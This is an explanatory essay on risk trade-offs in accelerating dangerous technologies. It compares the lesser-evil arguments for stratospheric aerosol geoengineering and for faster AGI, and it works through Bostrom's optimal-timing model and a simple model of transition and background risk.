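# Is It Ever Justified to Accelerate a Dangerous Technology to Escape Another Catastrophe?

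## The choice between two dangers

People sometimes argue that society should develop a dangerous technology faster because it could prevent something worse. Philosophers have examined this reasoning most closely in the debate over cooling the planet with reflective particles, which could disturb the climate in new ways but might limit warming if cuts in greenhouse gas emissions come too late. Some leaders of artificial intelligence companies now similarly argue that faster AI would help against climate change, disease and other threats. They are proposing a risk trade, which means accepting or raising one risk to lower another.

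In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute defines a "great downside dilemma" as a choice about whether to use a technology that would greatly improve the human condition if it worked but could destroy civilisation if it failed. Refusing the technology avoids that failure but leaves people with the problems it would have solved. Physicists faced such a choice before the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb in 1945, when some of them worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

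Baum wrote that "desperate circumstances can sometimes warrant taking desperate risks," and explained the dilemma with a game of Russian roulette. The player gets a million dollars for pulling the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers. Baum guessed that most of his readers would refuse to play, as he would. But if the player is broke, has a chronic illness she cannot afford to treat, and may not have many years left anyway, she has less to lose and the money could do far more for her. Playing then starts to look reasonable, even though the chance of death is still one in six.

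The player in this story risks only her own life, and she knows the exact odds. She has no reason to wait, since the revolver will be no safer next year. A new technology could kill people who never agreed to the risk, nobody knows the odds, and more work may well make it safer.

Baum applied the dilemma to two technologies that did not exist when he wrote: geoengineering in the stratosphere, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable across a wide range of domains. In his deliberately stark example, AGI is equally likely to kill everyone or to double the human population, with people living as well as before. The expected population is then the same with or without AGI, and slightly higher with it if the chance of doubling rises to 51%. Baum left open whether humanity should gamble on such a small margin. Most important here, he then noted that AGI is not the only threat,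 and asked what would follow if AGI had a 50% chance of killing everyone but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out from something else without it.

Baum therefore suggested that anything that keeps humanity out of desperate circumstances, such as cutting emissions or improving the lives of the world's poor, also makes the gamble on AGI less attractive. He partly recognised a limit to this approach. AGI might grow out of ordinary commercial computing, and a company that builds it for profit does not need a crisis as a reason.

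### How aerosol injection works

Stratospheric aerosol injection means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It imitates the effect of large volcanic eruptions. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, it threw about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, where it formed fine sulphate particles that reflected sunlight back to space. The Earth's surface was on average 0.5°C cooler the following year.

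In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry, used the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo to estimate how much sulphur it would take to cool the Earth deliberately. Six months after the eruption, about 6 million tonnes of its sulphur was still in the stratosphere, and earlier calculations had put the cooling effect at 4.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 0.75 watts for each million tonnes. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, so offsetting it would require maintaining roughly 5.3 million tonnes of sulphur in the stratosphere.

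Sulphur particles stay in the stratosphere for one to two years, compared with about a week in the lower atmosphere, so a small fraction of what industry already emits would be enough to cool the climate. Crutzen estimated the cost at about $25 billion per million tonnes and expected the climate to respond within half a year. No other available option works as fast, which is why the idea appeals to people who fear an emergency.

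The particles do not remove carbon dioxide, however. The gas keeps accumulating as long as people emit it and keeps acidifying the oceans, which Baum counted as a large threat to ocean ecosystems. The cooling would not bring back the old climate either. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles on the politics of geoengineering, reported that the cooling in simulations is uneven and always changes the water cycle. For some regions, the models differ on whether rainfall would increase or decrease.

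The particles also fall out within a couple of years, while the warming they mask could last for centuries. Someone would have to replace between half and all of the load every year for as long as greenhouse gas levels stayed high. Stopping injection suddenly during that time would cause rapid warming, known as termination shock. Another concern is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when one expects protection from the consequences. The fear here is that the prospect of artificial cooling will weaken efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions (mitigation). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) includes that fear among its main questions for US lawmakers.

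### Crutzen's proposal and what came of it

Crutzen's essay began with the problem that cleaning the air, as governments should, warms the planet. Sulphate particles near the ground contribute to more than 500,000 premature deaths a year, by the estimate he cited, but they also reflect sunlight and so offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases. The best remedy was to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but Crutzen judged attempts to do so "grossly unsuccessful". Stabilising carbon dioxide levels would have required a 60–80% cut in emissions, yet emissions had risen by 2% between 2001 and 2002.

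Crutzen had been sceptical of climate engineering until about two years earlier. He told Stafford (2006), in *Should we flood the air with sulfur?*, that "desperation" at the lack of international action had changed his mind. Baum's impoverished player reasons the same way, but Crutzen wanted to begin with computer modelling and then, if the results were encouraging, run small tests in the atmosphere. He thought deployment should wait until the benefits were proven to outweigh the harms and the climate was warming rapidly. He also wrote that the possibility should not become an excuse for inadequate climate policy.

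The proposal was old. In SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), a set of reflections on the essay's twentieth anniversary, the political scientist Ina Möller pointed out that scientific advisers to the US president had suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans in 1965. By 2003 and 2004, government bodies in the United States and a research centre in Britain were already holding workshops and writing reports on geoengineering. Other contributors remembered the essay breaking a taboo, and research papers multiplied after it appeared. Both accounts can be true, since interest was already growing when a Nobel laureate famous for his work on the ozone layer made it respectable.

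The emergency argument has since gained force, because carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2025, more than 25% above their level in the year of the essay. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a summit on intervening in the climate, and that they remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. According to SRM360, Britain accounts for 94% of the government funding committed to the field from 2026 onwards. The largest single sum, however, is the $75 million that private investors have put into Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company that hopes to earn billions by cooling the Earth with specks of silica, as Hiar reported in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (2026).

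Regulation is patchy. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida ban both research and deployment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026), which opposes such bans. On 20 October an Alaskan borough of just under 60,000 people became the first government to require permits for climate interventions, according to the same organisation's *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

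### Four decisions that people run together

"Should we pursue geoengineering?" can mean at least four things: whether to research it, develop it, develop it sooner, or deploy it. A person can consistently say yes to one and no to another.

Research examines what the technology would do, and much of it carries little physical risk. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) provides simulation data that let others study local effects without an outdoor experiment. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* describes a balloon test, funded by a British government agency, that will expose samples of mineral dust to the stratosphere for up to a few weeks and bring them all back to the laboratory. Development means producing particles, aircraft and a supply chain that a government could use, and deployment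 means using them to cool the planet.

Accelerating a technology means making it arrive sooner than it otherwise would, which is a separate decision from whether to build it at all. Yanai Yedvab of Stardust argued for acceleration in a report by the German broadcaster DW. He said the worst outcome would be for governments to discover in a decade that they need the technology and find the engineering and safety work unfinished. The geoengineering researcher David Keith answered that everything depends on public trust, and that he doubts private money is the way to earn it. Keith objects to who develops the technology and how, so someone could share his objection and still agree with Yedvab about the timetable.

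People disagree about how far to take solar geoengineering. Hundreds of researchers signed a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement that called for an end to public funding even for research. Crutzen and Baum both favoured research but did not endorse deployment. Baum thought nobody could yet say whether to deploy, and that the decision could wait. He also thought it quite plausible that civilisation could endure the worst of ordinary warming but would collapse if injection suddenly stopped. If so, civilisation should do without the technology, however painful the warming became.

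In practice, the boundary between research and deployment blurs. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, a plan for reducing the technical uncertainties, has four phases. Reviewing existing evidence takes two to three years, small outdoor experiments take four to eight, and tests of whether the particles spread around the globe as the models predict take another four to eleven. If run one after another, these three phases would last between ten and twenty-two years. In the fourth, "monitored cooling", scientists check the predictions as the planet begins to cool, which is deployment even though the plan lists it as a phase of research.

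There is also more than one way to accelerate the timetable. Starting the first phase earlier would bring deployment forward without losing any knowledge. Skipping the global tests would also save years, but Reflective expects those tests to reduce uncertainty about the cooling effect by about 66%, compared with 25% for the small experiments, so skipping them would mean deploying with much less knowledge.

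The decisions are even harder to separate with AI. Nuclear weapons need exotic materials, as Baum observed, whereas AGI might need only powerful computers and might build on narrower AI products that people want for other reasons. A firm that improves those products may bring AGI closer without deciding to.

### Background risk and transition risk

A patient with a weakened artery might face a 2% chance each year that it will burst and kill her. An operation would cure her, but 5% of patients die during it. The 2% is a background risk (some writers call it state risk), which is the yearly chance of catastrophe for as long as she stays in her present situation. The 5% is a transition risk, or step risk, which is the one-off chance of catastrophe in making the change. For a technology, the transition risk is the chance of catastrophe in introducing it.

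If she never has the operation, her chance of dying from the artery within twenty years is about 33%, so she should have it at some point. When to have it is a separate calculation. Suppose her surgeon expects a better technique in a year. If it lowers the risk of the operation from 5% to 4%, waiting would give her a total risk of about 5.9% (a 2% chance of dying during the year, plus 4% of the remaining 98%). That is higher than the 5% risk of operating now, so she should not wait. If the new technique lowers the risk to 2%, the total falls to about 4%, and waiting is better.

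Similarly, the question about technology is when the danger of one catastrophe justifies bringing another danger closer. An answer has to compare having the technology sooner with having it later. It is not enough to show that having it would be better than never having it, just as the patient's 33% is not enough to show that she should book the operation for tomorrow.

Neither of Baum's cases matches hers exactly. Aerosol injection would treat a symptom and leave the disease in place, and it would add a background risk of its own, because it could halt suddenly in any year that it continued. AGI is closer to the operation, if a successful AGI really would remove the other threats. By Baum's figures, humanity would then have a 50% chance of survival with AGI and 40% without it, which favours launching it at some point. Choosing when to launch requires knowing how the 60% risk of extinction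 without AGI is spread over time. If it were a constant yearly risk over a century, it would be about 0.9% a year, and a ten-year delay would carry a nearly 9% chance of extinction. The delay would still improve humanity's odds if ten years of safety work cut the launch risk from 50% to less than about 45%.

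## The argument that the new technology is the lesser evil

A lesser-evil argument defends a bad option on the ground that the only alternative is worse. *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010), carefully reconstructs the lesser-evil argument that Crutzen and others had made for stratospheric aerosol injection. Gardiner calls it the "Arm the Future" argument because it concludes that people alive now should research the technology so that future people can choose to use it. He doubts that future people would have only two options.

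### The nine steps of the Arm the Future argument

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change. An advocate who starts here is not selling aerosols as a cheap substitute, so she loses nothing by admitting that mitigation is better.
2. Governments have made little progress on it in about fifteen years. The evidence for this is strong: global emissions rose by almost 30% between 1990 and 2005.
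3. There is little reason to expect a change soon. This turns the record into a forecast. Crutzen called the hope that the world would now act decisively "a pious wish".
4. Without very substantial cuts soon, people may eventually have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, probably fifty or more years from now. This introduces the forced choice, though only as a possibility.
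5. Both options are bad. The advocate accepts that artificial cooling could do serious harm.
6. Geoengineering is less bad. Because this is a comparison, aerosols could be quite harmful and still be the better option.
7. So people who had to choose between the two should choose geoengineering. This is the moral core of the argument, and it is conditional: nobody has to spray anything unless the emergency comes.
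8. Unless serious research starts soon, people will not be able to choose geoengineering when the time comes. This gives the present generation something to do about a choice it will probably never face itself.
9. So research should start now.

Someone who accepts the other steps can still doubt the eighth. The economist Thomas Schelling warned, as Gardiner noted, that half a century of technical change could make today's preparations worthless. An advocate can reply that the preparations are slow. On a timetable like Reflective's, a government that began only when an ice sheet was collapsing would have to deploy particles nobody had properly tested.

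### Why opponents of geoengineering find it persuasive

Gardiner thought that the Arm the Future argument avoids the main weaknesses of simpler arguments supporters have offered. One of these, that aerosols are far cheaper than replacing the world's energy supply, counts only the cost of getting sulphur into the stratosphere. Gardiner compared this to deciding whether to have brain surgery by looking at the price of the knife.

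Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wanted scientists to research geoengineering freely while agreeing not to test or deploy it. He thought knowledge was worth having for its own sake. Gardiner answered that research money is limited, so geoengineering research would displace other projects that also yield knowledge. He also doubted that the work would stop at research, because people tend to finish big projects once they start them.

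The threat of catastrophe is a better reason to research geoengineering than low cost or curiosity. It is serious enough to outweigh a strong presumption against interfering with the climate, and it explains why this research should come before other research. It also appeals to a sense of duty to later generations. If people alive now are not going to cut emissions, they can at least leave their descendants a way to limit the damage.

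An opponent of geoengineering can accept this argument and still believe that spraying the stratosphere is reckless and that needing to do it would be a disgrace. The climatologist Stephen Schneider, who generally opposed geoengineering, recalled someone making the argument on a National Academy panel in 1992. Members had concerns about geoengineering, and this person asked them to suppose that scientists were confidently forecasting a choice between abandoning fossil fuels at drastic speed and enduring catastrophic change. In that case, the person argued, "we would simply have to practice geoengineering as the 'least evil'". Schneider reported that this "effectively countered" the panel's concerns, and Crutzen later cited the passage with approval.

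Philosophers who start from a presumption against geoengineering have also taken the argument seriously. Preston (2011) considered it as one of two reasons for suspending that presumption. Some environmental groups have since moved towards supporting research. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, the Environmental Defense Fund has launched a well-funded research programme, and the Natural Resources Defense Council now says it supports research.

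### The AI version

AI leaders have made a similar case informally, in interviews and speeches. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and now chairs it, has given most of the premises. The fullest statement is in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview by Perrigo (2025) for TIME magazine.

The case begins with the failure of existing efforts. Hassabis told Perrigo that he did not expect countries to act together on climate change quickly enough to make a meaningful difference. He thought only more technology, including technology developed with AI, could solve the problem.

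The next claim is that AI could succeed where those efforts have failed. Hassabis hoped that within about ten years it might help produce fusion power, better batteries and new superconductors, and perhaps cure all diseases. In February 2026 he was still optimistic, telling Fortune (2026) to expect "a new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with personalised treatments and cures for major diseases.

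Hassabis said that he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was on its way. He compared AI to the cavalry and added, "I think we need the cavalry today." On this view, the emergency has already begun, and a future without advanced AI is more frightening than one with it.

At an AI summit in Washington in 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was asked whether the industry could meet its growing demand for energy without missing conservation targets. According to TechSpot, he replied that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", since nobody had organised the effort to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain it. He conceded that people might make mistakes in how they used AI, but the danger under discussion was the energy use of data centres, not a loss of control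 over AI. Schmidt was therefore prepared to make climate change somewhat worse for now in the hope that AI would later do much more to reduce it. *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, points out that Schmidt also had a large financial stake in AI companies.

These statements support a strong argument for speed. Disease and climate change are already killing people, and existing efforts are not stopping them. If AI would stop them, each year of delay means more deaths. The argument's main strength is that the present is dangerous, which people who want to slow AI down often overlook when they compare it with AI.

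Neither man put the whole argument in that form, and Hassabis has often argued for caution. In 2022 he told Perrigo that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". In 2025 he made nearly every promise about AI's benefits conditional on people building it "properly and responsibly". He worried that criminals or hostile states would misuse AI and that its makers would lose control of increasingly autonomous systems, and he called the second problem "extremely difficult". He wanted international standards for how companies build and deploy AI.

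The statements from 2026 mix hope and alarm in the same way. In a World Economic Forum podcast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would help cure cancer and might help eradicate tropical diseases, but added that "there are these immense and grave risks". In July Hassabis called for "urgent action" during the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. In October he said that society had to balance regulation against opportunity, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

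Later that month he gave a long interview to the Wall Street Journal. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reported that he now expected AGI within two to three years, whereas in 2025 he had suggested five to ten. He thought the public was quite unprepared, but he opposed regulating something that even experts did not fully understand, because the rules would almost certainly be wrong and bad rules would do more harm than none.

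If AI will bring its benefits only when people build it well, building it sooner helps only if the hurry does not make that harder. Hassabis also told Perrigo that nobody yet knew enough to quantify the risk of losing control, and that benefits must "substantially outweigh the risk of harm", which is a stricter test than being the lesser evil. It is hard to see how anyone could show that AI passes this test while the risk remains unknown.

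### Where the two versions differ

The Arm the Future argument supports research, which leaves later people free to decide against deployment, while the AI version supports faster building. A laboratory usually learns how to make a more capable system by making one. If the danger is that people will lose control of such a system, some of that danger exists before anyone has decided to release it.

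An advocate of building AI faster therefore has to show that having it a few years earlier would prevent more harm than those years of safety work would. Crutzen did not need that premise, because he had to show only that later people would be worse off without the research.

Advocates of aerosols admit from the start that they are offering the second-best remedy, because aerosols only mask warming. AI, as Hassabis describes it, would help carry out the best remedy by making clean energy cheap. This makes the AI version of the argument more attractive in one respect, since success would remove a cause of the problem and not just a symptom.

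AI's advocates also promise help with many problems at once. Aerosol injection addresses only warming, and the case for it would disappear if countries cut emissions fast enough. The case for AI is harder to defeat, because if clean energy spread quickly without advanced AI, advocates could still cite cancer or another problem. This may fairly reflect the technology's many uses, but it means that no single success elsewhere would show that the world could safely wait. Citing more problems also gives advocates more to prove. Hassabis told Perrigo that climate change had no solution without more technology. He did not say that medicine would fail without AGI, and his own Nobel Prize was for AlphaFold, a much narrower system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

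Finally, the people who want AI usually want it for its own sake as well. In *Ethical Anxieties About Geoengineering*, the ethicist Clive Hamilton (2011) distinguished three reasons for developing ways to cool the planet artificially. Some people want the technology ready for an emergency, and others want it to buy time while clean energy gets cheaper. Both groups see it as a necessary evil. A third group thinks it may be the best option, in which case it is "a good thing because it widens choice". They would start using it as soon as it was ready and continue indefinitely.

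AI leaders are much closer to this last group. Hassabis told Perrigo that he had done everything in his life in pursuit of knowledge, and that he expected AI to be the most beneficial technology ever invented. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), his interviewer, James Manyika, describes Hassabis's ultimate goal as using AI to solve scientific problems and understand the deepest mysteries of the universe. Crutzen would have been glad never to need his particles, whereas Hassabis would presumably want to build AGI even if the climate were stable. His argument about climate change could still be right, but he has reasons to accept it that are unrelated to the climate.

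### If the choice really is forced

Both versions rely on the moral claim that if people really must choose between a catastrophe and a less harmful technology, they ought to use the technology. Two philosophers have defended this claim separately from the rest of the argument. Christopher Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, defends it for geoengineering. An opponent might say that geoengineering could have terrible effects that nobody foresees. Freiman answers that climate change could too, so the possibility of unforeseen harm cannot by itself rule out the technology.

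He also allows that people who benefit from an emergency measure may owe something to those it hurts. In an example he cites from the philosopher Eric Mack, someone freezing to death may break into an empty cabin but must later compensate the owner. Similarly, geoengineering might be permissible if it were the only way to avoid a catastrophe and the people it protected compensated the people it harmed.

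Toby Svoboda (2015), in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, addresses a more radical objection, drawn from Gardiner, that some emergencies may be moral dilemmas in which every available action is wrong. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must give up one of her children to the Nazis or lose both. Some readers think she does nothing wrong by choosing, while others think the choice stains her life even though she could not have done better. If a climate emergency were like that, cooling the planet could be the least bad option and still be wrong.

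Svoboda replies that people cannot have a duty to do the impossible, so at least one option must always be permissible. He considers an exception for people who cause their own dilemmas, such as someone who promises to be in two places at once and so must break a promise. But the people facing a climate emergency might not have caused it. They might be a later generation, or the citizens of a small island state that had emitted very little.

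He also objects that a true dilemma would leave people without guidance when they most needed it. If every option would do serious harm but one would do far less than the others, people surely ought to take that one. This is hard to explain if every option is equally forbidden.

Still, Svoboda thinks that people who deploy the technology should feel what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret. Williams imagined a careful driver killing a child who runs into the road. The driver has done nothing wrong, yet we would expect her to feel more than a bystander does. In Svoboda's view, people who cooled the planet in an emergency should likewise regret the failures that made it necessary, and any droughts they caused, while accepting that they had to act.

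The moral claim applies to AI as well as to sulphur. If humanity really had to choose between a catastrophe and a dangerous AI that would do less harm, refusing to build the AI would mean accepting the greater disaster. But someone who turned to AI with the attitude Svoboda recommends would regret having to expose other people to its risks, whereas Hassabis's talk of cavalry presents AI as a rescue to be welcomed without regret.

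The claim concerns what to do once only two options remain. It does not establish whether that moment will come or whether anyone should hurry to prepare for it. Svoboda says he does not endorse the whole lesser-evil argument, because it is far from clear that artificial cooling would be the best option in an emergency.

### The premises that both versions need

For either version to succeed, all of the following must be true:

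- **The threat is grave enough.** Without the technology, people would suffer a catastrophe serious enough to justify a dangerous response.
- **Better remedies will fail.** Slow progress so far is not enough. For AI, this must hold for each threat that an advocate cites, including those that narrower AI systems might deal with.
- **The technology will work in time.** Aerosols would have to cool the planet without disastrous side effects. AI would have to produce remedies that people actually adopt before the damage is done.
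- **It is the less harmful option overall.** The comparison must include the chance that the technology itself causes a catastrophe.
- **Preparing for the emergency does not help to cause it.** If research on aerosols weakened mitigation, or if building AI added more to warming than AI later removed, the preparation would itself be part of the danger.
- **Acting now is better than acting later.** For aerosols, this means that delaying research would leave later people without a usable option. For AI, it means that earlier benefits would outweigh whatever safety people could gain by taking longer.

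## The argument that waiting costs more than the risk

The last of those premises, that acting now beats acting later, needs numbers as well as arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) provided some for AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asked when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) to be launched, given that it might kill them all. On most of the assumptions he tried, they should want it within a few years, even when the danger was high.

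### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom thinks that Russian roulette, Baum's comparison, does not fit AI, because a player who puts the revolver down goes home safe. He prefers to compare the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Like the patient with the weakened artery, she is in danger whether or not she has the operation, and without it she can expect to live only several more months. (Baum's player, with her untreated chronic illness, was already close to being this patient.)

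The disease in Bostrom's analogy stands for ordinary death. About 170,000 people die each day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answered that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will die within decades. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases, reverse ageing, and help prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

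Bostrom restricted his analysis to a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may come to exist, including distant generations. He left that view for later work, along with what he called "arcane" matters, such as whether digital minds have moral status. This restriction affects his result more than any of his other assumptions.

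### How much risk would be worth taking

Suppose that people must either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. According to Bostrom, launching raises the quality-adjusted life expectancy of people now alive if

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

where

- x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone,
- m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence,
- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch,
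- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence, and
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the chance of dying is the same every year, a person's remaining life expectancy in years is one divided by that chance, so a 2.5% yearly risk means 40 more years. Without superintelligence, people can expect 1/m₀ more years, each worth q₀. With it, they have a 1 − x chance of an expected 1/m₁ more years, each worth q₁. Launching is better when (1 − x)·q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. Rearranging this inequality gives the condition.

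Bostrom's main case compares living about 40 more years without the launch to living about 1,400 more if it goes well. The first figure is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). The second is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If life is no better after the launch than before it, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than 40.

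His second, much more modest case assumes that superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing turned out to be incurable. The comparison would then be between 40 years and 60, so the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to about 67%.

These limits compare a launch today with no launch ever, so they cannot settle the date.

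### How long to wait

Bostrom next assumed that safety research lowers the launch risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. His solution implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s), where s is the yearly rate at which it falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch when it reaches about 19%. Starting from 50%, that would take a little over nine years.

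The faster safety research is, the lower the risk people should wait for, because they can reach it sooner. If research halves the risk each year, they should wait until the risk is about 3%. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, they should launch at about 69%, because more people would die during another year of waiting than the lower risk would save. Waits are therefore longest when safety research is slow but not hopeless and the starting risk is very high.

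Bostrom then changed the assumptions one by one. These are the best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the launch risk falls by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
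| They also expect life to be twice as good after the launch | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| They are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting matters more than it appears from the table. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years of life today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice what people already have, so if they must launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking drops from 97% to about 44%. If the risk were 50% and safety research were not reducing it, people who did not discount should launch at once, while people who discounted at 3% should never launch. Discounting can also favor launching earlier if life afterward would be far better, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

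Bostrom accounts for risk aversion because the first ten extra years of life probably mean more to a person than ten years added to a life of 1,390. As he noted, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He took a mild measure of this aversion from studies in health economics. Someone with that degree of aversion would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling her remaining years. Many people would refuse that too, and they should wait longer than the table indicates.

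Bostrom argued that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best wait, although he did not estimate by how much. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick cannot wait for better odds. He admitted that the best wait would be significantly longer if a person who reaches about seventy has already had a full life, because extra centuries would then be worth little and an early launch would mainly threaten young people who have not had their seventy years. He rejected this view because old age seems unappealing partly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. Even so, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

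### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The analysis so far has assumed that the launch risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks that researchers would learn much faster once they had a finished system to examine, test under restrictions and use as an assistant. He therefore divided the wait into the time until AGI exists and a deliberate pause before its full deployment. This led to his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before fully deploying it.

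In his scenarios, safety research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months of the pause and 25% a year for the next twelve. The risk then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. A pause therefore achieves most of its effect early. The first sixteen months cut the risk by almost half, while five years of research before AGI, at 5% a year, cut it by less than a quarter.

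This makes the model an argument for acceleration as well as against long delays. Suppose that AGI is five years away, that a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and that research before AGI lowers the risk by 5% a year. If people could have AGI immediately, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to take it, pause for about sixteen months, and launch at a risk of about 26%. Without the acceleration, they would launch five years later at a risk of about 20%. Accelerating adds about six percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, but it is still the better choice in the model because so many people would otherwise die during those five years.

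The argument for hurrying depends on a pause before launch. A company that rushed to AGI and launched immediately, perhaps because a rival was close behind, would do so at a 50% risk. Bostrom thought a leading developer could best pause by using up its lead over competitors, but he observed that any lead is now a matter of months. He worried that government-imposed pauses might push the work into military projects or become permanent. His rates of safety progress are also assumptions, and if researchers learn less during the pause than he supposed, much of the reason for hurrying disappears.

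Bostrom also considered tests that give partial information about how dangerous a finished system is. With such tests, a rule for responding to the results is better than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, such a rule extended the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowered the average launch risk from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortened the pause by two years and slightly raised the risk. Bostrom said the benefit depends on whether the people in charge would act on a failed test.

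### Most of the benefit comes from ending ageing

The 2.5% yearly risk in Bostrom's model is mostly the risk of dying from age or disease, which no climate policy or arms treaty could cure. These deaths are a catastrophe for each person who dies, but humanity survives them, so his argument differs from the case for a technology that would prevent a collective disaster.

If humanity ran a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence removed all of that risk but did nothing about ageing, the yearly chance of death would fall from about 2.6% to 2.5%. Under Bostrom's own formula, the highest acceptable launch risk would then be about 4% instead of 97%. An AI leader who cites Bostrom's figures to argue for a faster answer to climate change is therefore relying on numbers that depend mostly on a cure for ageing.

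Bostrom recognised that the cure might come without AGI. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, he wrote, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, after safety research had made the risk minimal. He calculated how a lower death rate would change the best time to launch but did not estimate how likely a lower rate was. This omission matters because narrower AI systems might help to develop treatments for ageing.

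### The trade without the cure for ageing

The following model, an illustration with invented numbers, leaves out ageing and asks only how to make humanity most likely to survive.

Humanity faces a background risk of b a year. The new technology would remove a fraction f of it, so the removable risk is fb. It would also add a lasting yearly risk, r, such as the chance that a society dependent on the technology suddenly loses it. Introducing the technology carries a transition risk, p, which falls by a proportion s each year as people make it safer.

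Consider waiting one more year. Humanity runs the removable risk fb for that year but avoids r, so the cost of waiting is fb − r. Meanwhile the transition risk falls by sp. The chance of a safe introduction was 1 − p, so it grows by a proportion sp/(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as this gain is larger than the cost. The best moment comes when they are equal, which is when

p/(1 − p) = (fb − r)/s

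The rest of the background risk drops out, because humanity faces it either way. With p at 10%, s at 5% and r at zero, the results are:

| Removable risk each year (fb) | Introduce it when p falls to | Wait | Chance of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | none | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | about 33 years | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | about 78 years | 1% |

The last column combines the removable risk during the wait with the transition risk at the end of it. Introducing the technology today would mean a 10% chance of catastrophe in every row. People should go ahead now if the removable risk is above about 0.56% a year, and wait if it is below that.

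Waiting too long can be a smaller mistake than not waiting at all. When the removable risk is 0.1% a year, the total risk is 5% with the optimal wait, nearly 7% with a wait twice that long, and 10% with no wait.

If r is greater than fb, the technology adds more risk each year than it removes. Introducing it sooner then has no benefit, and humanity would be safer without it even if the introduction itself were perfectly safe.

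The formula treats s as fixed, but hurrying could lower it. Developers in a race may skip tests or move safety researchers to other work. Suppose this reduced s from 5% to 2% when the removable risk was 0.1%. The best wait would grow to about 37 years, and even with that wait the total risk would be about 8% instead of 5%. A lower s also raises the level of p at which it is best to stop waiting, here from 2% to nearly 5%. A company that slowed safety research by racing could therefore argue, correctly, that further waiting would achieve less than it used to, even though its own racing was the reason.

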